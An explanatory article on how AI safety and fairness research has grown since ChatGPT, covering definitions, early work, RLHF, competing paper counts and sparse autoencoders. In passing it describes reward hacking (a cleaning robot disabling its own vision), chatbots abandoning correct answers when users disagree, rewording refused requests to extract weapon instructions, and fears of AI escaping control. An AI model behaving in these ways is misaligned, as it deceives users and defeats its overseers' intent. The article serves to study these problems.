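# The growth of research on AI safety and fairness since ChatGPT

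## Safety and fairness research before ChatGPT

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) safety try to keep AI systems under human control, doing what people intend, and out of the hands of people who would misuse them. AI fairness researchers study whether these systems treat people and groups unequally. Both fields have grown steeply since 30 November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and carries out written requests in ordinary language. Both were already growing before then, but estimates of how small they started and how fast they grew depend a good deal on what is counted, because "AI safety" has several meanings and some of them include fairness.

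### The main terms

Nine months before ChatGPT's release, Toner and Acharya (2022) wrote that the list of labels such as trustworthy AI, beneficial AI, friendly AI and ethical AI seemed to get longer every year. Their paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, called AI safety itself a "fuzzy catch-all".

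The narrowest common meaning of "AI safety research" is frontier safety research, which covers work on aligning, interpreting, testing or securing highly capable AI systems against misalignment, misuse and loss of control. For example, a tester might check whether rewording a refused request gets a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon. Silva and Oduro (2026) use nearly this definition to count conference papers in *Whose Safety?*, on the grounds that AI companies' own safety policies have about the same scope.

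Alignment, a part of frontier safety, means making an AI system pursue the aims its designers or users intend. It is a current problem for language models, which are AI systems trained to predict text. If the most likely continuation of a question on the web is a popular falsehood, engineers need a way to get the model to give the true answer instead.

Fairness research studies whether AI systems treat people and groups unequally, and how to measure or reduce that. A typical question is whether a program that analyses faces makes more mistakes on some people than on others. Fairness is the largest part of AI ethics research, which studies harms that AI causes to people and groups and also covers privacy, accountability and governance. Someone working on accountability might study how people can find out why an algorithm turned them down for a loan, and how they can appeal.

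Responsible AI is a broader term still. Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly statistical report, uses it to cover safety and security, fairness, transparency and privacy. It therefore includes research on whether a few small stickers on a stop sign can make a car's vision system read it as a speed limit sign. Many people would also call that research AI safety, but a count of frontier safety research would exclude it because it does not concern highly capable systems.

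### Where safety research came from

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety research to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, who both worried about machines that did not yet exist. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the idea of an AI vastly smarter than humans to a wide readership. Bostrom argues that because such a system could turn out wonderfully or catastrophically, work on alignment must begin before anyone builds one. Yudkowsky is more pessimistic and holds that any superintelligence built with current methods would escape control and cause human extinction. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, took up the cause and heavily influenced the field.

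This earlier work gave machine-learning researchers no experiments to run. In June 2016, six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley tried to supply some. Their paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), argued that researchers could study accidents productively without invoking superintelligence. Olah (2016) announced the paper in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, where he described most earlier discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative". The paper uses an office-cleaning robot as its running example and presents five problems as ways the robot could go wrong.

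Two of the five problems arise when the designer specifies the wrong goal. If the robot earns points only for cleaning quickly, it may knock over a vase in its way (a negative side effect). If it earns points for seeing no mess, it may disable its own vision (reward hacking). In the third, the designer knows the right goal but can't check often whether the robot is meeting it. The robot should throw out a candy wrapper and put aside a stray phone without asking about every object on the floor (scalable oversight). The remaining two concern learning. The robot has to experiment with ways of mopping without ever trying a wet mop on an electrical outlet (safe exploration), and behavior it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

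These questions needed research because the obvious fixes create new problems. For example, if the designer tries to protect the vase by subtracting points for every change from the room's starting state, the robot has an incentive to stop other people from changing the room.

Toner and Acharya found that the paper was the second most cited work in a group of 1,268 publications on the risks and future of AI, behind Ray Kurzweil's popular book *The Singularity Is Near* and ahead of *Superintelligence*.

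### Where fairness research came from

Fairness researchers started with systems already in use. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that classify a person's gender from a photograph. They found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one standard collection of test photographs and 86.2% of another, so a program could do badly on darker faces and still get a good overall score. On a new collection that they balanced by gender and skin type, error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

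A year later, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) found racial bias in a commercial program that American health systems used to pick out patients with complex needs for extra help. The program used each patient's predicted cost as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. But the health system spends less on Black patients, who have poorer access to care. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Correcting the disparity would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

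In the terms of *Concrete Problems*, the designers of the health program had specified the wrong objective. Safety and fairness researchers remained largely separate despite this similarity, and Roytburg and Miller found that the two groups seldom write papers together.

The face study appeared at the first Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, in New York in February 2018. The conference grew out of workshops held over more than four years, and according to its first press release, it had 17 peer-reviewed papers and over 450 attendees. In 2019 it joined the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists, and after the 2020 meeting it took its present name, FAccT. Silva and Oduro count 70 papers at the 2020 meeting and 174 at the June 2022 meeting, about ten times as many as at the first and five months before ChatGPT came out.

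*Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the 224 papers and abstracts from the conference's first four meetings and found that fairness and machine learning dominated. Some members of the community had complained that mathematical definitions of a fair outcome were crowding out harder questions, such as how to govern AI.

### ChatGPT and reinforcement learning from human feedback

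OpenAI built ChatGPT with an alignment technique. The underlying language model had learned to predict text, which is a different goal from being useful to the user. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that this mismatch can lead a model to make up facts, produce toxic text or ignore the instruction.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way to narrow that gap. First, people write good answers to a set of requests, and engineers train the model to imitate those answers. The model then produces several answers to each of many further requests, and people rank them. A second model, the reward model, learns from the rankings to predict which answer people would prefer. Finally, engineers train the original model by trial and error to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model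 is needed because people are too slow and expensive to make all the judgements that training requires.

The method is several years older than ChatGPT. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, worked with Atari games and simulated robots, and gave concerns about misaligned AI as part of their reason for doing so. Earlier researchers had learned from human comparisons in simpler settings; the new work scaled the idea up. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the one they liked better. The system gave each clip a total score *r*, and assumed that the chance of a person preferring clip A to clip B is

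P(A over B) = exp(*r*(A)) / [exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))]

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring option's chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until they fit the choices people made. With about an hour of this feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a goal that is hard to write as a formula.

By early 2022 OpenAI had used RLHF, the best-known alignment method of the period, to turn its language model GPT-3 into a series of models called InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors to write and rank answers. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks where answers should have used only information from a supplied text, InstructGPT made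 things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It did not do significantly better than GPT-3 on two standard tests of social bias, one of the main problems fairness researchers studied.

OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same method as InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected the data. The main changes were the conversational format and free public access. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) warned that the chatbot sometimes wrote plausible nonsense, obeyed harmful instructions or showed bias, and asked users to report problems. Paul Christiano and John Schulman, two of the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems*, also worked on InstructGPT, and Schulman is listed first in the acknowledgments to the ChatGPT post.

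### How much research there already was

*AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020), from the University of Zagreb, was an early attempt to count the field's papers. The researchers searched three academic databases for papers from 1985 to 2019. They defined the field broadly, under eleven headings ranging from reward hacking to fairness, privacy, ethics and policy, and adjusted their search terms until about 90% of a sample of results was on topic. Research rose significantly from 2015. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an output, contributed most of the growth. Research on fairness grew slightly, and there was hardly any on AI policy before 2018.

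Much of this research had little to do with Bostrom's concerns. *Expert Systems with Applications* published the most technical papers in the count, and decision trees and fuzzy systems were among the most common keywords. Juric and colleagues also point out that the number of places to publish was growing, which would inflate any such count. But a considerable amount of safety work appeared outside peer-reviewed outlets, as preprints or blog posts, and some organisations had decided not to publish most of theirs, which would lower the count.

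Toner and Acharya reached a similar date by a different method. They sorted through groups of papers that cite one another and kept eight that dealt with robustness (whether a system holds up under attack or in unfamiliar conditions), interpretability, or reward learning, the family of methods that includes RLHF. The eight groups contained 15,197 papers, less than 1% of AI research. The robustness groups contained almost nothing before 2014, began to grow around 2015 and grew rapidly from around 2017. Two papers from 2014 and 2015 seem to have prompted this growth; the first showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make a program label a picture of a school bus an ostrich. European researchers were unusually active in interpretability. Toner and Acharya suggest that the European Union's 2016 privacy law may have contributed, because some lawyers read the law as giving people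 a right to an explanation of automated decisions.

Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which publishes data on research trends, counted about 30,000 articles related to AI safety from 2017 to 2022 in *The state of global AI safety research*. The field grew by 315% over that period, so for every 100 articles in 2017 there were 415 in 2022, an average increase of roughly 33% a year. ChatGPT was public for only the last month of those six years, so it can have had almost no effect on this growth.

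Despite that growth, ETO estimated that safety made up only about 2% of AI research. ETO counted a broad range of work as safety research, including prominent clusters on algorithmic fairness and gender bias, but it excluded articles without an English title or abstract.

Few papers addressed frontier safety before ChatGPT. Silva and Oduro's count begins in 2020 with eight conferences: NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, where most peer-reviewed machine-learning research appears, plus one general AI conference, two on language processing and two on ethics. Among 6,946 accepted papers, they found 34 on frontier safety (0.5%) and 318 on AI ethics. The evidence for a boom before ChatGPT is therefore strong for safety broadly defined, which included much research on robustness and interpretability, but much weaker for frontier safety. Any later growth rate for frontier safety is measured from a base of a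 few dozen papers a year.

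## How the papers are counted and what the counts show

Researchers whose counts extend past ChatGPT's release all find growth, but they disagree widely about how much. *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), reports that responsible AI papers at six conferences roughly tripled between 2020 and 2025. Over the same five years, Silva and Oduro found a 38-fold increase in frontier safety papers at ten conferences. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covers journals and preprints as well as conferences, reports that AI safety research roughly quadrupled between 2018 and 2023. The results differ mostly because each group defines its subject and decides which papers to count differently.

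### ETO's trained classifier

ETO has by far the largest collection of papers. According to ETO's *Documentation*, its database combines records from five sources and covers more than 280 million scholarly articles, including preprints (papers that authors post online, often before peer review). One classifier identifies the articles about AI, and another identifies which of those concern AI safety.

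ETO defines safety research as work on getting AI systems to do their job in real use with as few harmful side effects as possible. This covers robustness, explainability, alignment and monitoring. ETO includes fairness research because it treats illegal discrimination as a malfunction. It assumes, for example, that the designers of a credit-scoring program do not intend it to discriminate illegally by race. ETO counts papers on how to build a particular idea of fairness into a program, but not papers on which idea of fairness is right. It also leaves out research on indirect effects, such as whether widespread AI might destabilise some kinds of government, and most research on protecting privacy.

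To teach the classifier this definition, ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as safety research or not. Other researchers at CSET independently marked 256 of the same articles. The two sets of labels matched 75% of the time, which is not very high for a yes-or-no question, since coin tosses would match half the time. ETO then wrote 83 rules of thumb, most based on particular words, phrases or dates. It used the rules to roughly label a larger set that included 15,000 unread articles, and trained a statistical model on the result.

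ETO checked the model against labels its staff had made by hand. Of the articles the model marked as safety research, 73.1% were safety research (its precision), and it found 79.8% of all the safety articles (its recall). These errors partly cancel out. For every 100 articles the model marks, about 27 do not belong, but it misses 18 or 19 that do, so the true number would be about 92. ETO's totals may therefore be more accurate than its labels for individual papers. But ETO picked some of the hand-labeled articles from safety-related conferences and workshops, so the error rates could be different across the whole database.

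Some of the 83 rules use the publication year as a clue, which is a more worrying problem for measuring growth. If these rules treat recent articles as more likely to be about safety, the classifier will produce some growth even where there is none. Delays in the data have the opposite effect, because new articles take time to reach the database and the latest year therefore looks smaller than it was.

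With this method, ETO counted about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023. The yearly number rose 312% over that period, with an especially big jump in 2023, ChatGPT's first full year. But ETO had found almost the same growth, 315%, for 2017 to 2022 in its previous edition, so the two percentages alone do not show that growth sped up. In a newer edition covering 2019 to 2024, ETO lists 11,829 articles with American authors, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles in all.

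In the data for 2018 to 2023, safety still made up about 2% of AI research, because the rest of AI research was growing quickly too. For example, ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that research on large language models grew 886% between 2019 and 2024. The 2% is a rounded estimate, though, so the share could have risen from 1.5% to 2.4%.

### The AI Index's keyword search

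The AI Index covers six conferences: NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, the general AI conference AAAI, and two conferences on ethics, FAccT and AIES. Stanford HAI searches their papers for keywords related to responsible AI and sorts the results into four topics: privacy and data governance, fairness and bias, transparency and explainability, and security and safety.

The search found 329 papers in 2019, 489 in 2020, 644 in 2021 and 696 in 2022. After ChatGPT's release, the number rose 43% to 992 in 2023, 29% to 1,278 in 2024 and 19% to 1,521 in 2025. The fastest growth, 49%, was in 2020.

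Responsible AI made up between 7.6% and 8.0% of accepted papers at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI in 2025, a share that Stanford HAI describes as flat since 2019. On these figures, responsible AI research has grown at about the same rate as AI research as a whole.

A keyword search is easy to run and repeat, but it misses papers that don't use the expected words. The results for FAccT give a rough idea of how often this happens. Nearly every paper there should count as responsible AI, yet the search found only 67% of them in 2025. At AIES it found 55%. Since the search misses so many papers at conferences devoted to the subject, it probably misses many elsewhere too.

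Keyword searches also return irrelevant papers. Silva and Oduro point out that "alignment" can refer to lining up two images, and that "bias" is an ordinary statistical term.

Some of the changes from year to year look odd as well. Responsible AI fell from about 13% of AAAI's papers in 2024 to 8% in 2025. The number of papers with American authors halved in one year, from 788 to 394, while the total rose by 19%. Stanford HAI calls the resulting switch from an American to a Chinese lead sharp but consistent with China's lead in AI publishing overall. That overall lead would not explain why American output halved suddenly, and a change in the data or the matching could also be responsible.

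### Silva and Oduro's model-based classification

Silva and Oduro had a language model read the abstracts of papers from ten conferences: the AI Index's six, three on language processing (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL), and EAAMO, a small conference on equity and access in algorithms. They collected 69,344 main-track papers from 2020 to 2025 and dropped 54 that had no usable abstract.

In the first stage, the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash put each paper into one of four classes by its main focus: AI ethics, frontier safety, the reliability and explanation of narrower systems, or general machine learning. Its instructions were to choose ethics or safety in unclear cases, because a later stage could remove a paper but not restore one. The model kept 3,172 papers as safety and 5,202 as ethics.

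In the second stage, a variant of the same model reread the kept papers with much longer instructions and scored how central the safety or ethics concern was, from 1 for a side note to 3 for the main goal. Silva and Oduro dropped every paper that scored 1, which left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

Written rules settle the borderline cases and affect the results considerably. Research on small changes to a photograph that fool an image-recognition program counts as reliability, but research on similar attacks against a large language model counts as safety. General research on how models represent things internally also counts as safety, even if it uses a toy model. Research that aims to explain a decision to the person it affects counts as ethics, as does most research on social bias in language models.

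The table sets the safety totals beside the AI Index's totals for responsible AI. The figures for 2021 and 2022 cover both years together.

| Year | Papers at ten conferences | Frontier safety papers (Silva and Oduro) | Safety share | Responsible AI papers at six conferences (Stanford HAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% | 489 |
| 2021–2022 | 16,935 | 126 | 0.7% | 1,340 |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% | 992 |
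| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% | 1,278 |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% | 1,521 |

The number of safety papers more than tripled between 2023 and 2024, the sharpest change in the counts. AI ethics grew from 318 papers in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025 but stayed at roughly 5% to 7% of the total, and safety overtook it in 2025.

### How reliable the model's labels are

Unlike a keyword search, a language model can use context to tell one meaning of "alignment" from another. It can still be wrong, so Silva and Oduro gave samples of the papers to a second model, Gemma 4, with the same instructions. In the first stage, the two models agreed on whether to keep or drop 98% of the sampled papers.

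That figure is less impressive than it sounds. Each model drops nearly nine papers in ten, so they would agree on about 78% of papers even if they picked at random. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means the models agree no more often than chance would predict, and a kappa of 1 means they always agree. Silva and Oduro report a kappa of 0.89 for the first stage, which is very good. In the second stage, the models decided whether a paper's concern is central enough to count. They agreed on 85% of papers, but chance would produce about 72% agreement, so kappa is only 0.46. Silva and Oduro call this their weakest label. They add that kappa tends to understate agreement when one answer is much more common than the other, and that Gwet's AC1, a measure without this problem, is 0.79.

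One of the two researchers also read the titles and abstracts of 124 papers on which the models disagreed, and made 131 judgements about the disputed labels. The main model was right in 96 cases, or 73%. It was right in 29 of the 34 cases about whether a paper's concern was central enough, but in only 12 of the 30 cases from the first stage. In the other 18 first-stage cases, it kept papers it should have dropped, such as papers about bias in the statistical sense. The second stage is meant to fix this kind of mistake.

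Nobody checked the papers on which the models agreed, so any mistakes the models share would go unnoticed. There was also only one human judge. In ETO's experience, people disagreed about one article in four, which suggests that a second judge might have given rather different answers.

The weak second-stage label has a large effect on the growth rate. Silva and Oduro report that the share of papers passing the first stage was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher than the final share in every year, and conclude that the generous first stage did not create the trend. The rise in percentage points is indeed about the same either way, but the growth rate is not, because adding 1.5 to 2 points changes the 2020 share of 0.5% far more than the 2025 share of 6.4%. By the first-stage labels, safety would have gone from 2% or 2.5% of papers in 2020 to about 8% in 2025, a three- to fourfold increase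 in share instead of a thirteenfold one. Safety research clearly grew much faster than the conferences, but a slightly looser standard would have multiplied the starting count and made the 38-fold figure much smaller.

The definition of safety affects the counts even more than the choice of model. Roytburg and Miller also classified conference papers. They kept those that matched a list of keywords, then used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify each paper's main contribution as ethics or safety. Silva and Oduro found 4,317 papers that both teams had classified. Of the 2,091 that Roytburg and Miller called ethics, 81% were also in Silva and Oduro's ethics class. Of the 1,882 that Roytburg and Miller called safety, only 27% were in Silva and Oduro's safety class, while 31% were in reliability and 32% in general machine learning.

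Most of this gap comes from deliberate choices about what to count as safety. Roytburg and Miller include robustness, uncertainty and verification, but Silva and Oduro do not. Other papers use safety vocabulary in a different sense, as in "conservative" reinforcement learning. A reader therefore can't compare one team's count of "safety papers" with another team's count for a later year.

### Larger conferences or a larger share

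If a conference doubles in size and nothing else changes, it will publish twice as many safety papers. To see how much of the growth comes from this, write the number of papers on a subject as

papers on the subject = accepted papers × share of accepted papers

Between 2020 and 2025 the ten conferences grew by a factor of 2.90, and frontier safety's share of their papers grew by a factor of 13.0. Multiplied together, these give the 38-fold increase (37.7 before rounding). Logarithms turn the multiplication into an addition, so that each factor gets a definite portion of the growth:

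ln 37.7 = ln 2.90 + ln 13.0, or 3.63 = 1.07 + 2.56

Larger conferences therefore account for 1.07/3.63, or 29%, of the growth in frontier safety papers, and safety's larger share accounts for the other 71%.

The same calculation can be done for the AI Index, because Silva and Oduro list how many papers each conference accepted. The six conferences in the AI Index accepted 5,417 papers in 2020 and 15,945 in 2025. The two sources roughly agree, since multiplying the 2025 totals by the AI Index's published shares gives about 1,480 responsible AI papers, close to the AI Index's count of 1,521.

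| Subject, 2020–2025 | Growth in papers | Growth of conferences | Growth in share | Portion due to larger conferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI (Stanford HAI) | ×3.11 | ×2.94 | ×1.06 | 95% |
| AI ethics (Silva and Oduro) | ×3.81 | ×2.90 | ×1.31 | 80% |
| Frontier safety (Silva and Oduro) | ×37.7 | ×2.90 | ×13.0 | 29% |

Using a baseline closer to ChatGPT's release makes little difference for frontier safety. The number of papers rose 20-fold, from an average of 63 a year in 2021 and 2022 to 1,282 in 2025, and larger conferences again account for about 29% of the increase. Responsible AI's share of papers at the six conferences fell from 2022 to 2025, because the number of responsible AI papers grew by a factor of 2.19 while the conferences grew by a factor of 2.40.

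Under the looser first-stage labels, the split changes, and larger conferences would account for a little under half of the growth in frontier safety papers from 2020 to 2025. With either set of labels, most of the growth comes from frontier safety making up a larger share of papers, which is not true of ethics or of responsible AI in general.

This is arithmetic and does not identify causes. The conferences themselves may have grown partly because ChatGPT drew people into AI research.

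### Why one share stayed flat and the other rose

Frontier safety grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of papers, while responsible AI as a whole stayed near 8%. This may seem strange, because frontier safety is supposed to be a part of responsible AI.

The share of papers on responsible AI could stay flat while the share on frontier safety grew, if frontier safety papers replaced papers on other responsible AI topics. Suppose a conference accepts 1,000 papers a year, and 80 of them are about responsible AI. If the number on frontier safety rises from 5 to 60 and the number on other responsible AI topics falls from 75 to 20, the broad share stays at 8% while the frontier safety share grows twelvefold.

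Silva and Oduro's rules make some shift of this kind likely. They count attacks on image-recognition programs as reliability research and attacks on chatbots as safety research, so a researcher who switches from one to the other changes class, perhaps without any change in interests. Few papers could have met the safety definition in 2020, also because there were few highly capable systems to study. Part of the measured growth therefore comes from a change in which systems people work on.

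But in the AI Index's breakdown by topic, where a paper can count under more than one topic, security and safety received 37% of the labels in both 2022 (285 of 777) and 2025 (641 of 1,756). That share should have grown if frontier safety had displaced other responsible AI research. Newer work could have replaced older work within security and safety, but the published totals do not separate the two.

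Ethics research did not shrink as safety research grew. Together, the papers Silva and Oduro count as ethics or safety rose from 5.1% of all papers in 2020 to 12.4% in 2025. By their method, responsible AI as a whole could have kept the same share only if research on reliability and explanation fell by about seven percentage points, and their yearly figures do not show whether it did.

A simpler explanation is that the AI Index's keywords miss many of the new papers. In 2025 the Index found 641 papers on security and safety, which should be a wider topic than frontier safety, yet Silva and Oduro found 1,282 on frontier safety alone. They included four more conferences, which published 4,215 papers that year. For those conferences to account for the difference, 15% of their papers would have to be about frontier safety, but the average across all ten conferences was 6.4%.

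Some of the missing papers may be counted under another heading. Interpretability is the largest safety subfield in Silva and Oduro's count, but a keyword search could easily put it under transparency and explainability. Other papers may not match the search terms, since an author can describe a way of training a chatbot on human preferences without mentioning safety.

Both explanations are probably partly right, but the second seems more important. The flat 8% share is good evidence that papers using the established vocabulary of responsible AI have grown about as fast as the conferences, but weak evidence that safety research has grown no faster.

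### What conference counts miss

Silva and Oduro left out journals, preprints, workshops and company reports. They also left out the special tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where researchers publish standard tests for AI models, so their count may miss many new safety tests. The AI Index also covers only its six conferences. ETO includes preprints and journals, but it cannot count research that companies keep private, and scholarly databases do not normally include essays from web forums.

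These omissions make every total too low, but their effect on growth rates is harder to judge. A field that began partly on blogs and forums may have moved towards conferences as reviewers became more familiar with it. Some of the increase since 2020 would then be the kind of research that people used to publish elsewhere. But if companies and independent groups now publish more of their work as reports and web posts, the conference counts would understate the growth.

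## What language models gave safety researchers to study

Before 2022, safety researchers had few systems to experiment on that resembled the AI they were worried about. Much of their work was theory or used imaginary examples, such as a robot that cleans offices, and many of the experiments used image classifiers or programs that play games. None of these systems could mislead a user or explain how to make a weapon, so researchers had to argue by analogy from them to highly capable AI.

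With ChatGPT, researchers could study some of these dangers directly, and the experiments were cheap.

### Cheaper experiments

Anyone could notice a problem by typing questions into ChatGPT's web page, but typing was too slow for measuring it. Sending questions from software solved this, and OpenAI and its competitors let customers do so. They charge by the amount of text, so a thousand short questions may cost no more than a few dollars.

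In February 2023 Meta released Llama, a family of language models, to researchers. The models were open-weight, meaning that outsiders could download the trained parameters and run, inspect or change the models on their own machines. Smaller open-weight models already existed, including OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, but Llama was much closer to the models behind commercial chatbots.

Researchers can test a chatbot's behavior without having to train a model themselves. To find out whether chatbots abandon correct answers when a user disagrees, for example, a researcher could write 500 factual questions and ask the model each one twice, the second time adding that the user believes a particular wrong answer. A short program, or another language model, would then count how often the reply changes. A few years earlier, she would first have had to build a system that could hold a conversation.

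If a researcher tests a model with 500 questions, other groups can check her result by putting the same questions to the same model. They can also test a newer model, which may be enough for another paper. Exact repetition is only assured with open-weight models, though, because companies update and withdraw the models they sell access to.

Open weights also make different experiments possible. A researcher who uses a model through a programming interface mostly sees its inputs and outputs. With the weights, she can also read the numbers inside the model as it processes a sentence, change some of them and see how the answer changes. She can also retrain the model to see whether a safety measure survives. Much interpretability research would be impossible without the weights.

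The timing is consistent with the idea that access to language models drove the growth in safety research. A model that appeared in the winter of 2022–23 would lead to experiments during 2023 and conference papers mostly from 2024, when the number of frontier safety papers more than tripled. But public alarm and funding were rising at the same time, so the timing alone can't show that access was the cause.

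### How the subject matter moved

Of the safety papers that Silva and Oduro found, 72% are about interpretability, red-teaming (testing a system by deliberately trying to make it misbehave) or alignment training, which includes RLHF. Interpretability is also the largest subfield in another count, which covers only NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR but runs from 2019 to mid-2026.

| Subfield | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 | NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, 2019–2026 |
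|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 657 |
| Red-teaming | 422 | 286 |
| Alignment training | 398 | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | 127 | 298 |
| Safeguards | 124 | 199 |
| Scalable oversight | 113 | 164 |
| All safety papers | 2,182 | 2,328 |

The two counts differ a lot on adversarial robustness, or how well a system withstands inputs designed to fool it. This subfield is hard to separate from red-teaming, and the classifiers seem to have divided papers between the two differently. Together, the two subfields make up 25% of safety papers in both counts.

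The counts also differ for the early years. At the three main conferences, adversarial robustness was the largest subfield from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. In Silva and Oduro's data, interpretability and monitoring already made up 56% of safety papers in 2020. This is probably because Silva and Oduro count attacks on image classifiers as reliability research, which would remove many early robustness papers. The three conferences also accepted only 26 safety papers in 2020, so moving a few to another heading could change the ranking of subfields.

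After that, research on attacking, testing and restraining models grew fastest. Silva and Oduro's categories for this work, which include red-teaming, alignment training and safeguards, rose from 18% of safety papers in 2020 (about 6 papers) to 60% in 2025 (about 770). Silva and Oduro connect the shift with the arrival of chat models. Interpretability and monitoring papers also increased, from 19 to about 417, but their share fell to 33% because the total grew faster.

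Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal decision-maker would reason and act, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. Its share shrank because experimental research grew rapidly while the number of agent foundations papers changed little, from 6 to about 8.

This pattern supports the view that access to language models helped cause the growth. Nearly all the growth was in research that needs a model to test, whereas alarm and money could have produced more theory too. The evidence isn't conclusive, since funders may have preferred experiments and theorists may publish elsewhere.

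### Sparse autoencoders

One line of interpretability research shows how access and low costs helped a method spread. When a language model processes a word, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers had hoped to learn what a model was representing by looking at its neurons, the units that produce many of these numbers, but a single neuron often seems to respond to several unrelated things. *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes one neuron in a small language model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

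A possible explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. For example, a layer with two neurons could represent three concepts as arrows 120 degrees apart on a graph with one neuron's activation on each axis. At least one neuron would respond to all three concepts, so it would be hard to interpret alone. But if only one concept is present at a time, the direction of the arrow identifies it.

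A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that tries to find these directions. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, it takes a list of activations *x* and turns it into a second list *c*, which is often longer. It then tries to rebuild the original from *c*:

*c* = ReLU(*Mx* + *b*)

*x̂* = *M*ᵀ*c*

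ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of the table of numbers *M* is one direction, called a feature, and each entry in *c* gives the strength of one feature. Training adjusts *M* and *b* to make the following quantity as small as possible:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + α‖*c*‖₁

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second is the sum of the strengths of all the features in use, multiplied by a weight, α. Suppose the activations form an arrow of length 1. A single feature pointing the same way can rebuild the arrow with strength 1. Two features at right angles, each 45 degrees from the arrow, would need strengths of about 0.71 each, or 1.41 in total. Both options rebuild the same arrow, but the single feature has the lower loss because its total strength is lower. The penalty therefore pushes the autoencoder to describe each set of activations with only a few features,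 which researchers hope will match the concepts the model uses.

### The first papers and the tools that followed

Cunningham and colleagues mainly studied two small open-weight models from the Pythia family. The smaller one has 70 million parameters, and GPT-3 has about 2,500 times as many. Training one autoencoder took less than an hour on a single graphics processor. Three of the five researchers belonged to EleutherAI, the nonprofit that developed Pythia, and none listed an affiliation with a company that builds large language models.

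They also used commercial models to label features, because an autoencoder can produce thousands of them, far too many for a small team to label by hand. For each feature they tested, the researchers showed GPT-4 some passages where the feature was strongly active and asked for a description. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict how active the feature would be in other passages. The feature's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activity, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. The work was cheap partly because OpenAI donated the credits for this step and a cloud company provided computing.

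The results were promising but uneven. Among the first five features in one layer, a feature for words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, one for legal terms scored 0.19, and another scored slightly below zero. On average, the features scored well above the alternatives in the early layers but only slightly above them in the last layer.

Some features clearly affected what the model wrote. Removing a feature that was active on apostrophes mainly made the model less likely to predict an "s" next, as in "let's". But the autoencoder lost some information. Replacing one layer's activations with the autoencoder's rebuilt version raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40, roughly like going from 25 equally likely next words to 40.

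The next month, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which applied a sparse autoencoder to a one-layer language model. They put the features it found on a public website. Cunningham and colleagues had released their code, and later groups trained and published larger sets of features. Newcomers could then start from existing features instead of training their own.

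By January 2025, the wider field of mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to work out the computations inside models, extended well beyond a few companies. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) was written by researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, nonprofits such as EleutherAI and FAR AI, and universities including Harvard, MIT and Northeastern. In October 2026, a University of Luxembourg review, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), covered 138 studies of sparse autoencoders in language processing.

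### Doubts about usefulness

Many of those studies test whether the features are useful, and simpler methods have often done as well or better. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a test in which researchers tried to make an open-weight Llama model answer in a chosen language. The simple method takes the difference between the model's average activations in different conditions and adds it while the model is writing. It scored 84.5, compared with 42.3 for adding autoencoder features. The two methods were applied to different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

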